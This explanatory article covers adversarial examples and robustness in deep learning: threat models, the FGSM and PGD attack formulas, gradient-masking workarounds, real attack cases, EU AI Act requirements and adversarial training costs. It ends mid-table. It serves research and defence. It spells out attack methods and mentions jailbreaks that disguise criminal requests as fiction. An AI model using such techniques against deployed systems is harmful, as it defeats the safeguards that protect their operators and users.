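# Handling both adversarial and clean inputs as a requirement for deployed deep learning systems

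## Clean inputs, adversarial inputs and the two accuracies

Deep learning trains neural networks, which are functions with many layers and often millions of adjustable numbers, on large collections of examples. An image classifier, for example, takes a photograph as a list of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "stop sign". Developers usually test a classifier on photographs that come from the same source as the training examples but were kept out of training. That test leaves out inputs built to make the system fail, which many systems receive once they are in public use. Spammers reword messages until they get past a filter, and malware authors rearrange a program until a scanner classifies it as harmless. A deployed system has to handle these inputs as well as ordinary ones, and a change that improves performance on one kind often reduces it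 on the other.

### Clean and adversarial examples

A clean example is an input that nobody has altered or chosen to make the system fail. Researchers have never settled on one definition of an adversarial example. The most useful comes from Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, he defines it as an input that an attacker has deliberately designed to make a model err. The input need not be a slightly altered copy of a clean one. He counts his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which the model tagged only as "material", because he went looking for a setting that would confuse the model. He judges errors against the correct answer, which human perception only approximates, since people fall for illusions too. He also counts inputs that fail to fool the model, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. Gilmer,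 Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt the same definition and stress that what matters is who supplied the input.

Most experiments use a narrower kind of adversarial input, x + δ, made by adding a small perturbation δ to a clean image x. This is partly because having people label every image that an attack program produces would be slow and expensive, whereas the correct label of x still applies to x + δ if the perturbation is small enough. Goodfellow calls this set-up a toy game that is good for basic research but does not model real security problems. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept most of this criticism but still think the exercise is worthwhile. They argue that a model that resists small perturbations may still fail against a more realistic attack, but one that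 cannot resist them almost certainly will.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A threat model states the assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, because without one, often no experiment could prove the defence wrong.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any error, while a targeted attack requires a particular one. For example, someone trying to enter a secure building by fooling its face recognition must be mistaken for a person with access, and gains nothing from being mistaken for someone without it.

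A white-box attacker has the full model, including its learned parameters, and knows how any defence works. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge, but the term's exact meaning varies between papers. In some, the attacker can query the model and see its probabilities, in others only the final label, and in others nothing at all. Even an attacker who sees nothing can succeed, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image that fools a model the attacker trained also fools the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the white-box case. They borrow this rule from cryptography, where designers assume the attacker knows the method and keep only a small, replaceable key secret.

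Attackers differ most in their capabilities, which Gilmer and colleagues arrange from most to least constrained. The most constrained attacker receives a randomly drawn clean image and may make only changes that no human could detect. A less constrained attacker may make any change that preserves the content. For example, a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, because viewers don't mind and the pirate only has to evade the automatic copyright filter. The least constrained attacker may submit any input.

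### The perturbation budget

Perturbation experiments fix the attacker's capability with a single number, the perturbation budget ε, and a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of δ. Two norms dominate:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ| over all coordinates i

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … )

An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and experimenters usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel at once, each by up to 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. A value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. An ℓ2 budget instead limits the total size of the change, so the attacker may make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

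Perturbation sizes in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can't be compared directly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones at the customary settings, which are ℓ∞ 8/255 or ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and ℓ∞ 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. Although 8/255 is only about 0.031, an attacker who shifts every value by that amount produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times what the ℓ2 setting permits. Bunzel therefore treats the ℓ2 setting as the weaker threat.

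### Two accuracies

Write f(x) for the label that the model gives to input x, y for the correct label, and n for the number of test examples. Let 1{…} equal 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false. Then

clean accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1{ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ }

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ }

The minimum in the second line represents the attacker's choice of perturbation. An image scores zero if any permitted perturbation makes the model misclassify it.

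Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may always choose δ = 0 and leave the image alone. An image that scores 1 in the second formula must therefore also score 1 in the first. Robust accuracy also cannot rise as ε grows, since a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) gives a typical series for a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy is 92.77% at a budget of zero, which is its clean accuracy, then 87.01% at 1/255, 80.58% at 2/255, 66.83% at 4/255 and 44.85% at 8/255.

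A standard model, meaning one trained only for accuracy on clean examples, usually has a robust accuracy of zero. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at the same budget, while the best standard model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%.

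Averages over random trials cannot replace the second formula. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure, but an attacker searches for failures deliberately and may find one quickly.

### How an attack finds its perturbation

The oldest quick method is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training a network means lowering its loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, tells for each pixel value whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the harmful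 direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the model's learned parameters. One gradient computation is enough.

Why so small a change should do so much damage is easiest to see in a linear model. Suppose a classifier computes a score w·x + b and answers "A" when the score is positive and "B" when it is negative. Let the input have 1,000 coordinates and let every weight be either +0.05 or −0.05. With ε = 0.03, an attacker facing an "A" lowers each coordinate that has a positive weight by 0.03 and raises each coordinate that has a negative weight by 0.03. Each move takes 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015 off the score, which is nothing much. But all thousand moves push the same way, and together they take off

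ε · Σᵢ|wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁ = 0.03 × 50 = 1.5

although no coordinate has moved by more than 0.03. An input with a clean score of 1.2 lands at −0.3, and the answer flips from "A" to "B". Random noise of the same size hardly matters, because the pushes mostly cancel. With random signs the typical shift is 0.0015 × √1,000, or about 0.05, some thirty times smaller.

The attacker's shift also grows with the number of coordinates, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays the same. With 2,000 coordinates instead of 1,000 and the same weights, the attack shifts the score by 3. Images have thousands of coordinates or more, so small changes can add up to a large shift. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier, a logistic regression trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25. That ε is large, but the digits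 are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them.

For a linear model, FGSM finds the exact worst case. A deep network is nonlinear, so the gradient at x describes the loss well only near x, and one long step may miss the worst case. Stronger attacks, of which projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard version, take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each, and move the result back inside the budget whenever it leaves. Researchers still dispute whether near-linear behaviour explains the weakness of deep networks, but the idea that many small input changes add up to a large effect is a good starting point.

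### Why a robustness figure needs a named attack

Running the model on a test set gives its exact clean accuracy on that set. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size, because that would require searching all the perturbations inside the budget. Experimenters instead run an attack and count the images on which it fails. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines robust accuracy this way, as the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a fixed attack. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this figure is an upper bound on the true one, because a better attack might have fooled the model on more inputs.

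How loose the bound is depends on the attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that its CIFAR-10 network had 46% accuracy against a white-box multi-step attack and 64% against weaker black-box attacks that transfer from other models. On its own, the 64% figure would overstate the network's robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that runs without hand-tuning, and tested it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

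Robustness figures can be accurate and still not be comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that the success rate of a planted trigger that steers a robot along the attacker's chosen path measures a different risk from that of a printed patch that only disrupts the robot's task. Reports should therefore state the norm, the perturbation budget, the attacker's access and the attack used alongside each robustness figure.

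### Why the attack must be adaptive

Naming a strong attack is not enough either if the defender built the defence to stop that attack. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. The order of moves matters a good deal, because attackers can study a deployed model, which stays fixed, before they choose an attack. If they had to commit first, the defender could collect their examples and train on them, and Goodfellow observes that the defender then usually wins.

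The most common form of illusory robustness is gradient masking. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient, so a defence that makes the gradient useless will stop them, even though the harmful perturbations still exist. For example, a defence might first pass the image through a clean-up step that is not smooth enough to have a usable gradient, which stops off-the-shelf PGD. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, noticed that such a step returns nearly the image it received, so the attacker can run the real step forwards but compute the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack. With this and two related techniques, they examined nine defences presented at one leading conference as robust to white-box attacks, and broke six completely and one partly, each under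 the threat model its authors had chosen.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen later defences that had already been tested with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This also limits AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein offer only as a minimum test for new defences.

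### The same demand on a language model

The same requirement applies to a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. It should answer benign requests and resist hostile ones, such as requests for help with a crime that are disguised as fiction. Its clean accuracy is the share of benign requests it answers properly, and its adversarial accuracy is the share of hostile requests it resists.

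Language models differ from image classifiers in two ways. Text has no natural equivalent of the 8/255 perturbation limit used for images, and a hostile prompt need not resemble any benign one, so attackers face relatively few constraints. The proof that robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy also no longer applies, because the two are measured on separate sets of inputs. A language model can resist every hostile request by refusing all requests, which would make it useless, whereas an image classifier must name the right class to score on an attacked image. A language model's resistance figure is therefore not very informative without the matching figure for benign requests.

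### What is open to trade

Wen and Itti (2019), in *Adversarial Training*, call robustness to both kinds of input a "critical requirement". They also observe that most inputs in real applications are clean, so accuracy on them should be as high as possible. Most strong defences, however, lower clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues warn that any such loss may be too much where attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm. Bunzel compares the loss to an insurance premium, and says that 2 points may be acceptable but 10 may make the model unusable. A deployer therefore has to decide how much performance on clean inputs to give up, and for how large a gain on attacked ones.

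## How handling both became a requirement

For years, developers judged neural networks mainly by their accuracy on clean examples. Wen and Itti date the change to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and, separately, Biggio and colleagues showed that small, carefully computed changes to an input could make leading models misclassify it. After that, a high score on clean photographs was no longer enough to show that a model was fit to deploy. By 2019, Wen and Itti wrote that the requirement to handle both clean and adversarial inputs had already emerged.

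Wen and Itti argue that because networks are vulnerable, a deep learning system has to be robust to both clean and adversarial examples. But a vulnerability matters in practice only if somebody has a reason to exploit it, and they give no evidence about attackers. Their one remark about real use, that most test data are clean, is a reason to protect clean accuracy, but it could equally be a reason to put fewer resources into defence. Whether the requirement is "critical" depends on who attacks deployed models, how often, and with what result.

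### Three practical difficulties

Wen and Itti explain more thoroughly why the requirement is hard to meet. They list three difficulties with adversarial training, a defence in which a network learns from adversarial examples, usually alongside clean ones.

One difficulty with adversarial training is the computation it requires. Producing a single adversarial example takes several gradient computations, and developers often make more than one for each clean image. Wen and Itti estimate that storing these examples at least doubles the memory needed, and that training on both clean and adversarial images at least doubles the computation. They report that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 could take several days on a single graphics processor. They also say that only laboratories with hundreds of such processors can use the method, but this can only be true for datasets much larger than CIFAR-10.

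Another reason is the accuracy trade-off. Wen and Itti write that adversarial training "sometimes" hurts accuracy on clean inputs, and they link this loss to the cost of computing. A developer who wants to save money may train a network only on adversarial examples, leaving out unaltered images. Researchers have also offered other explanations, and this one would not account for a loss that persists when a network trains on both kinds of image.

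The last difficulty is that a training set can hold only a finite variety of attacks, and none that have yet to be invented. In 2017 Tramèr and others proposed adding perturbations made against other models, and their method won a competition for defences. This increases the variety, but it is still limited. Wen and Itti argue that too little variety lowers accuracy on both clean and adversarial examples.

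They illustrate the difficulties with three imaginary companies. One has the computing budget to train only on clean examples, another only on adversarial examples, and a third on both. Their proposal, which stores perturbations inside the network's parameters, is meant to help all three. Even without the proposal, the example shows that a company's computing budget partly determines how well it can handle both kinds of input.

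### Documented attacks on deployed systems

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examined the evidence about attackers that Wen and Itti left out. They count an attack as "real-world" if it was malicious, happened outside academia, and affected an organisation that did not want it. They started with the case studies in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and dropped those that had no other detailed source or relied on human effort alone. After adding prominent papers that claim practical attacks, they had eight cases.

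| Case | Who was behind it | Did it involve an input built to make a model err? |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus bypass | Outside party that disclosed the flaw | Yes |
| Proofpoint spam filter evasion | Outside party that disclosed the flaw | Yes |
| Exposed face-recognition data and code | Outside party that disclosed the flaw | No |
| Printed patch on a hat, against face recognition | Academics | Yes |
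| Sound that fools a speaker-verification system | Academics | Yes |
| Copying of a translation model | Academics | No |
| Tax-office fraud in China | Criminals | Yes |
| Alleged copying of Google's search results by Bing | A competitor, which disputed the account | No |

Three of the eight are academic demonstrations. In three more, someone outside the company found and disclosed a weakness that may never have been exploited for gain. Only one is a confirmed crime. The last is a commercial dispute from 2011 in which, as Raff and colleagues note, neither side needed machine learning.

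Cylance's antivirus product combined a machine-learning detector with a whitelist that kept it from flagging harmless programs. Outsiders worked out what the whitelist favoured and used this to make malicious files pass as benign. A component that improved performance on clean inputs had therefore made the product weaker against adversarial ones. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies, because antivirus companies sell their products to home users and anyone can study a copy. They also point out that the attack was a rediscovery, since Lowd and Meek had described a similar weakness in spam filters in 2005, eight years before the papers that made adversarial examples a concern for deep learning.

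The Proofpoint case was milder, and it shows that evading a model does not always defeat the system around it. An outside party evaded one machine-learning filter, but the company's product had other layers of detection that the attack did not touch. Raff and colleagues judge the remaining risk low.

The tax fraud, the one confirmed crime on the list, did far more damage. A government office in China used face recognition to validate invoices, and criminals obtained $77 million by impersonating people with stolen photographs and deepfakes, which are synthetic images or videos of real people. A deepfake counts as an adversarial example under Goodfellow's broad definition, since somebody designed it to make the model err. But most robustness research uses a threat model in which the attacker makes a small change to a legitimate image, and this does not cover deepfakes. Training the face-recognition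 model to withstand perturbations of 8/255 would probably not have stopped the fraud.

Raff and colleagues attribute the shortage of real attacks mainly to attackers having easier options. White-box attacks, which succeed most reliably in experiments, require knowledge that few outsiders have. The researchers cite experiments by Richards and others (2021) in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything. An intruder with enough access to mount a white-box attack can usually reach the same goal more easily another way. For example, somebody who wants to change a patient's diagnosis could alter the medical record directly instead of perturbing the scan.

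This is a reasonable explanation, but the list probably undercounts attacks. A company may never notice a successful evasion, and may not publish it if it does. The rule against human-only attacks also excludes cases that matter to a deployer, such as the Twitter users who manipulated Microsoft's Tay chatbot into producing racist messages in 2016. Gilmer and colleagues would count these users as attackers, because their definition depends on who supplied the input, however little computation went into it. All eight cases on the list date from 2021 or earlier and already appeared in the paper's 2023 preprint, so we can learn little from them about attacks on today's chatbots or on agents that read web pages.

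### What case lists leave out

A list of cases can show that attacks occur, but it cannot give the attack share ρ, the fraction of inputs in deployment that are adversarial, without the total number of inputs over the same period. Raff and colleagues rate the likelihood of different attacks with labels such as "low" and "medium", which they say are based on their own judgement. The 1% attack share in a worked example of their cost model is also an assumption.

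A deployer can do better by taking a random sample of the model's predictions and having people check each one carefully. Raff and colleagues recommend such audits partly because they put a probable ceiling on the attack share. Suppose that reviewers examine 3,000 randomly chosen inputs and find no attack. If the true share were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean sample would be

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

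so the deployer could rule out a share above about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise an attack when they see one, which is doubtful for a good deepfake or a perturbation too small to notice. It also describes the period of the sample, and an attacker who finds a weakness next month may send thousands of inputs in a day.

Even an accurate count could mislead, because a count of attempts includes many that fail, while a count of reported losses omits attempts that did no harm. A low share also doesn't imply low losses, as the $77 million fraud shows. The eight cases support a narrower use of the word "critical". Raff and colleagues see a special risk for banks, for governments, whose opponents include other states, and for companies that supply models for customers to build into their own products. They think robust models are not yet worth the cost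 for the average company, but they expect this to change because attackers will turn to adversarial examples once ordinary security has closed the easier routes.

### What companies were prepared to do

Companies had not generally treated the requirement as critical. Raff and colleagues cite Siva Kumar and others (2020), who surveyed 28 companies in 11 industries and found that only 6, about 21%, were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Raff and colleagues also cite Boenisch and others (2021) and Bieringer and others (2022) for the finding that most practitioners are completely unfamiliar with the subject.

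With 28 companies, the survey is too small for a precise estimate. Six companies were ready, and three more would have raised the share from 21% to 32%. The answers are also ambiguous, because a company that assigns nobody to robustness may not know about the threat, or may have examined it and decided that its money is better spent elsewhere. The findings on unfamiliarity make ignorance the more likely explanation for many of them. If so, their inaction is weak evidence about the size of the risk. The answers also predate the wide use of chatbots, so they are a poor guide to how companies staff this work today.

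### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made handling both adversarial and clean inputs a legal requirement for some systems. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and sets extensive requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include certain medical devices, machinery and toys, and systems that pose a significant risk of harm in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement.

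The European Commission's *Article 15*, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers, the companies that put the systems on the market, must state the accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. The article also names adversarial examples, which it defines as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

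That definition is close to Goodfellow's and contains no perturbation budget. Robust accuracy at 8/255 would therefore cover only part of what a provider has to consider. The article also calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks "where appropriate", so a provider may rely partly on monitoring or on components outside the model.

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act uses "robustness" differently from machine learning researchers, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains. In Article 15, the term concerns unintended errors and faults, such as a change in image format after a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, while resistance to deliberate attacks falls under "cybersecurity". An expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines had treated resistance to attacks as part of technical robustness, but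 the Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first official draft of the Act. Measurements of "robust accuracy" under attack are therefore evidence mainly for the cybersecurity requirement.

A separate chapter covers large language models as general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for those that pose systemic risk. A high-risk system may still contain such a model. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model past its safety constraints) closer to cybersecurity than to robustness in the legal sense.

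### How much resistance is enough

Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for clean accuracy or for resistance to attacks. Drawing on other parts of the Act, Nolte and colleagues interpret the "appropriate" level as depending on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Providers must balance the different requirements, and the remaining risk has to be acceptable but need not be eliminated. Nolte and colleagues argue that the law could hardly demand more, because nobody can anticipate every kind of attack and attackers adapt to each defence.

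Models could not meet a zero-failure rule even on small benchmark images, since the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison still fails on about a quarter of test images at the usual perturbation budget. Because the legal standard refers to the state of the art, a level of resistance that is appropriate today may no longer be so once better defences are widely available.

The article's wording is stricter about accidents than attacks. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but only "resilient" to attempts by unauthorised third parties. Nolte and colleagues think this may be because providers have more control over their own systems' faults than over other people's attacks. Defences must also suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a provider with good evidence that attacks are rare and would do little harm could argue for a lighter defence,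 particularly if a heavier one would lower accuracy in ordinary use. Regulators have not yet tested that argument, and a bank would find it hard to make.

The Act does not settle the trade-off between the two accuracies either. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether it is unavoidable, and they call for technical standards to specify how providers should measure accuracy, especially when they use it to assess robustness. Researchers often measure robustness by the gap between accuracy on unaltered and altered inputs, with a smaller gap counting as better. For Bunzel's most robust CIFAR-10 model, the gap is about 18 percentage points. A model with 50% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy would have a gap of only 5 points, although it is far worse on both. A standard would need to require both accuracies, because the gap alone would rank the worse model higher.

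### Deadlines and unfinished standards

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them. According to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. The National Law Review lists systems for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone group. According to the regulation's preamble, one reason for the postponement was that technical standards arrived late.

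Those standards are supposed to define "appropriate" in terms a provider can check. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by 30 April 2025. Once the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, the standard becomes harmonised, and authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. In October 2025, with the work behind schedule, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure. A draft AI standard that receives a positive result in its public enquiry can skip the usual formal vote, and the committee will deal with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but objections to a first edition may not change it.

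The draft standard most relevant to adversarial examples is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity for AI systems. Its scope, as published by the German standards institute DIN (2026), mentions adversarial examples explicitly. The standard is also meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure adequately achieves a given goal. The scope does not specify these criteria, which could include a minimum robust accuracy under a named attack or could consist of procedures, such as a requirement to test with adaptive attacks and document the results.

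The draft has progressed slowly. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*, lists August 2025 as the due date for submission to enquiry and May 2026 as the actual date. The enquiry ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to the Lithuanian Standards Board's *prEN 18282* (2026). The listed publication date is 12 January 2027, which would leave less than eleven months before the first deadline. The European Commission will need part of that time, because it reviews each standard before deciding whether to cite it (*General FAQ*).

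Providers will also be able to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting the Article 15 requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. The EU restated this rule in the Omnibus. The limit on what the declaration covers could matter a great deal for adversarial examples, because a declaration that covers only conventional software security would not show whether the model resists inputs built to fool it.

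*AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, includes a list of standards from July 2026. A European standard on quality management, EN 18286, had been published. The cybersecurity draft and prEN 18281, a draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems, were still in development. Clean accuracy and resistance to attack may therefore be covered in different documents. Unless one of those documents also addresses the trade-off between accuracy and resistance, a provider could follow both and still have to decide for itself how many points of clean accuracy to give up for a defence.

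## How adversarial training works and what it costs

Adversarial training is the defence providers are usually considering when they have to trade clean accuracy for resistance to attacks. It is the most widely studied defence and one of the few that still helps against strong attacks. It slows training and usually makes the finished model less accurate on clean inputs. Developers can measure both effects, but the size of each depends a good deal on the comparison they choose.

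### The min-max objective

Standard training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss on the training examples as small as possible. Adversarial training tries to make the loss small on the worst input that an attacker could produce within the perturbation budget. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

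min over θ of E [ max over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where E stands for the average over the training examples (x, y). The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, for the same reason nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly. Developers therefore run an attack and train on whatever perturbation it finds. If the attack misses the worst perturbations, the training loss is lower than the true worst-case loss, and the network may learn to withstand little besides that attack.

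### PGD training step by step

The standard choice for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). For each batch of training images, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Set the perturbation δ for each image to zero, or to a random point inside the budget.
2. Run x + δ through the network, compute the loss, and work backwards through the layers to get its gradient with respect to the pixel values.
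3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss: δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ₓL).
4. Project the result back into the budget by cutting every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε, then cut x + δ to the range of valid pixel values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken K steps.
6. Compute the loss on the final x + δ, using the correct label of the clean image, and update θ to reduce it.

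Wang and colleagues use ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. A pixel value of 100 can then rise to 102, 104, 106 and 108 in four steps. If the gradient is still positive, the fifth step would take it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient has turned negative, the fifth step lowers the value to 106, so PGD can correct a move that one long step would have got wrong. A pixel that starts at 253 stops at 255, the maximum pixel value.

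The procedure discards the perturbations after each update and computes new ones for the next batch, because a perturbation that fooled the network earlier may no longer fool it. Wen and Itti describe an older form of adversarial training that computes the perturbations once and keeps them. Their estimate that the method at least doubles the memory needed for training examples applies to that form.

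### Counting the computation

Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, which is roughly the work of an ordinary training update. An update with K attack steps therefore costs

K passes for the attack + 1 pass for the parameters = K + 1

times as much as a standard one. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps to train their CIFAR-10 network, which makes each update about eight times as expensive. A developer who also trains on the clean copy of each image pays for one more pass.

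Raff and colleagues give a much higher estimate, 100 to 1,000 times the computation of standard training. Attack steps alone would explain this only if the developer took between 99 and 999 of them per update, far more than is usual. The higher estimate could still be reasonable for a whole project, since robust models often need to be larger. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Bubeck and Sellke about networks trained on n examples with d coordinates each. About n parameters are enough to fit the examples, but fitting them smoothly, so that small input changes have small effects, takes at least n × d. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that would be 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million parameters. A larger network, more training and a new search for good settings all multiply the factor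 of eight, but eight is the better estimate for the same network and the same number of updates.

Measured times for adversarial training are lower than one would expect from the warnings of 2019. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained an 85-million-parameter image model on CIFAR-10 using one consumer graphics card, and estimate 4.9 hours for all 40 passes through the data. They started from a pretrained model, which saves much of the work. Wen and Itti used a much smaller network and one FGSM example per clean image. They report that their own alternative to adversarial training took 59% of the time, saving 43.5 minutes. By those figures, adversarial training took about 106 minutes, or 1.7 times as long as the alternative's 63.

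Updating fewer parameters doesn't shorten training much, because every attack step still has to pass through the whole network. When Wang and colleagues trained only about 5% of the parameters, peak memory fell from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB but training time stayed the same. LoRA, which freezes the network and trains small added matrices, took 7.1 hours, longer than training all the parameters.

### Cheaper attacks and how they fail

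The obvious way to reduce computation is to take fewer attack steps. Fast adversarial training replaces PGD with a single FGSM step, so each update takes about two passes. Other methods reuse gradients. FreeAT, for example, computes the gradients for the pixels and the parameters in one backward pass and updates both at once. A third approach, YOPO, avoids most of the full backward passes by computing the attack from the network's first layer.

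A fairly mild weakness of gradient reuse is that the perturbation is always slightly out of date, because it comes from the network before its latest update. Lechner and colleagues note that these stale perturbations still improve robustness in practice.

Single-step training can fail much more badly, in what researchers call catastrophic overfitting. FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the loss rises steadily along its one long step. Training can lower the loss by bending the loss surface so that a full-length step lands somewhere harmless, while a shorter or slightly different step would still cause an error. Accuracy against FGSM then stays high while accuracy against PGD collapses, sometimes within a single pass through the data, and a developer who monitors training only with FGSM will not notice. Wang and colleagues list several later methods that make single-step training more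 stable, for example by penalising changes in gradient direction within the perturbation budget.

### Measuring what the training bought

The attack used for testing should therefore be stronger than the one used for training. The standard test is AutoAttack, which consists of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically and each try to increase a different loss. Another searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It alters random squares of the image and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

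Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used, even for genuine defences. The adversarially trained model of Wang and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 43.60% against 20 steps of PGD, 42.96% against 100 steps and 41.16% against AutoAttack. The robust accuracy of MART, a variant that gives more weight to misclassified examples, falls from 48.73% against 20 steps of PGD to 44.73% against AutoAttack, which reduces its lead over plain adversarial training from 5.1 points to 3.6.

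RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to test models from many papers at fixed perturbation budgets. It lists each model's clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, architecture and year, and whether the developers used extra training data. Readers can therefore compare defences that different groups would otherwise have tested differently. Because RobustBench relies on AutoAttack, it has the same limits against new defences.

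### A warning from Wen and Itti's experiment

Gradient masking can make a weak test very misleading. Wen and Itti's results from testing their own proposal, for example, need to be checked with a stronger test.

A fully connected layer in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant called a bias. Wen and Itti replace the ordinary bias in these layers with a "perturbation bias", which they update with the sign rule from FGSM. This bias is meant to disturb the network from inside so that the weights adapt to perturbations, even though training uses only clean images. Ordinary training already computes the gradient needed for the update, so the method adds little computation. Their written objective doesn't quite match this description, because it minimises the loss over both the bias and the weights, whereas an attacker would try to raise the loss.

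The experiments tested the idea on LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, with two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing). All attacks used FGSM with ε = 0.3.

| Training images | Network | MNIST, clean | MNIST, FGSM | FashionMNIST, clean | FashionMNIST, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | Plain LeNet | 99.01% | 18.08% | 89.17% | 11.87% |
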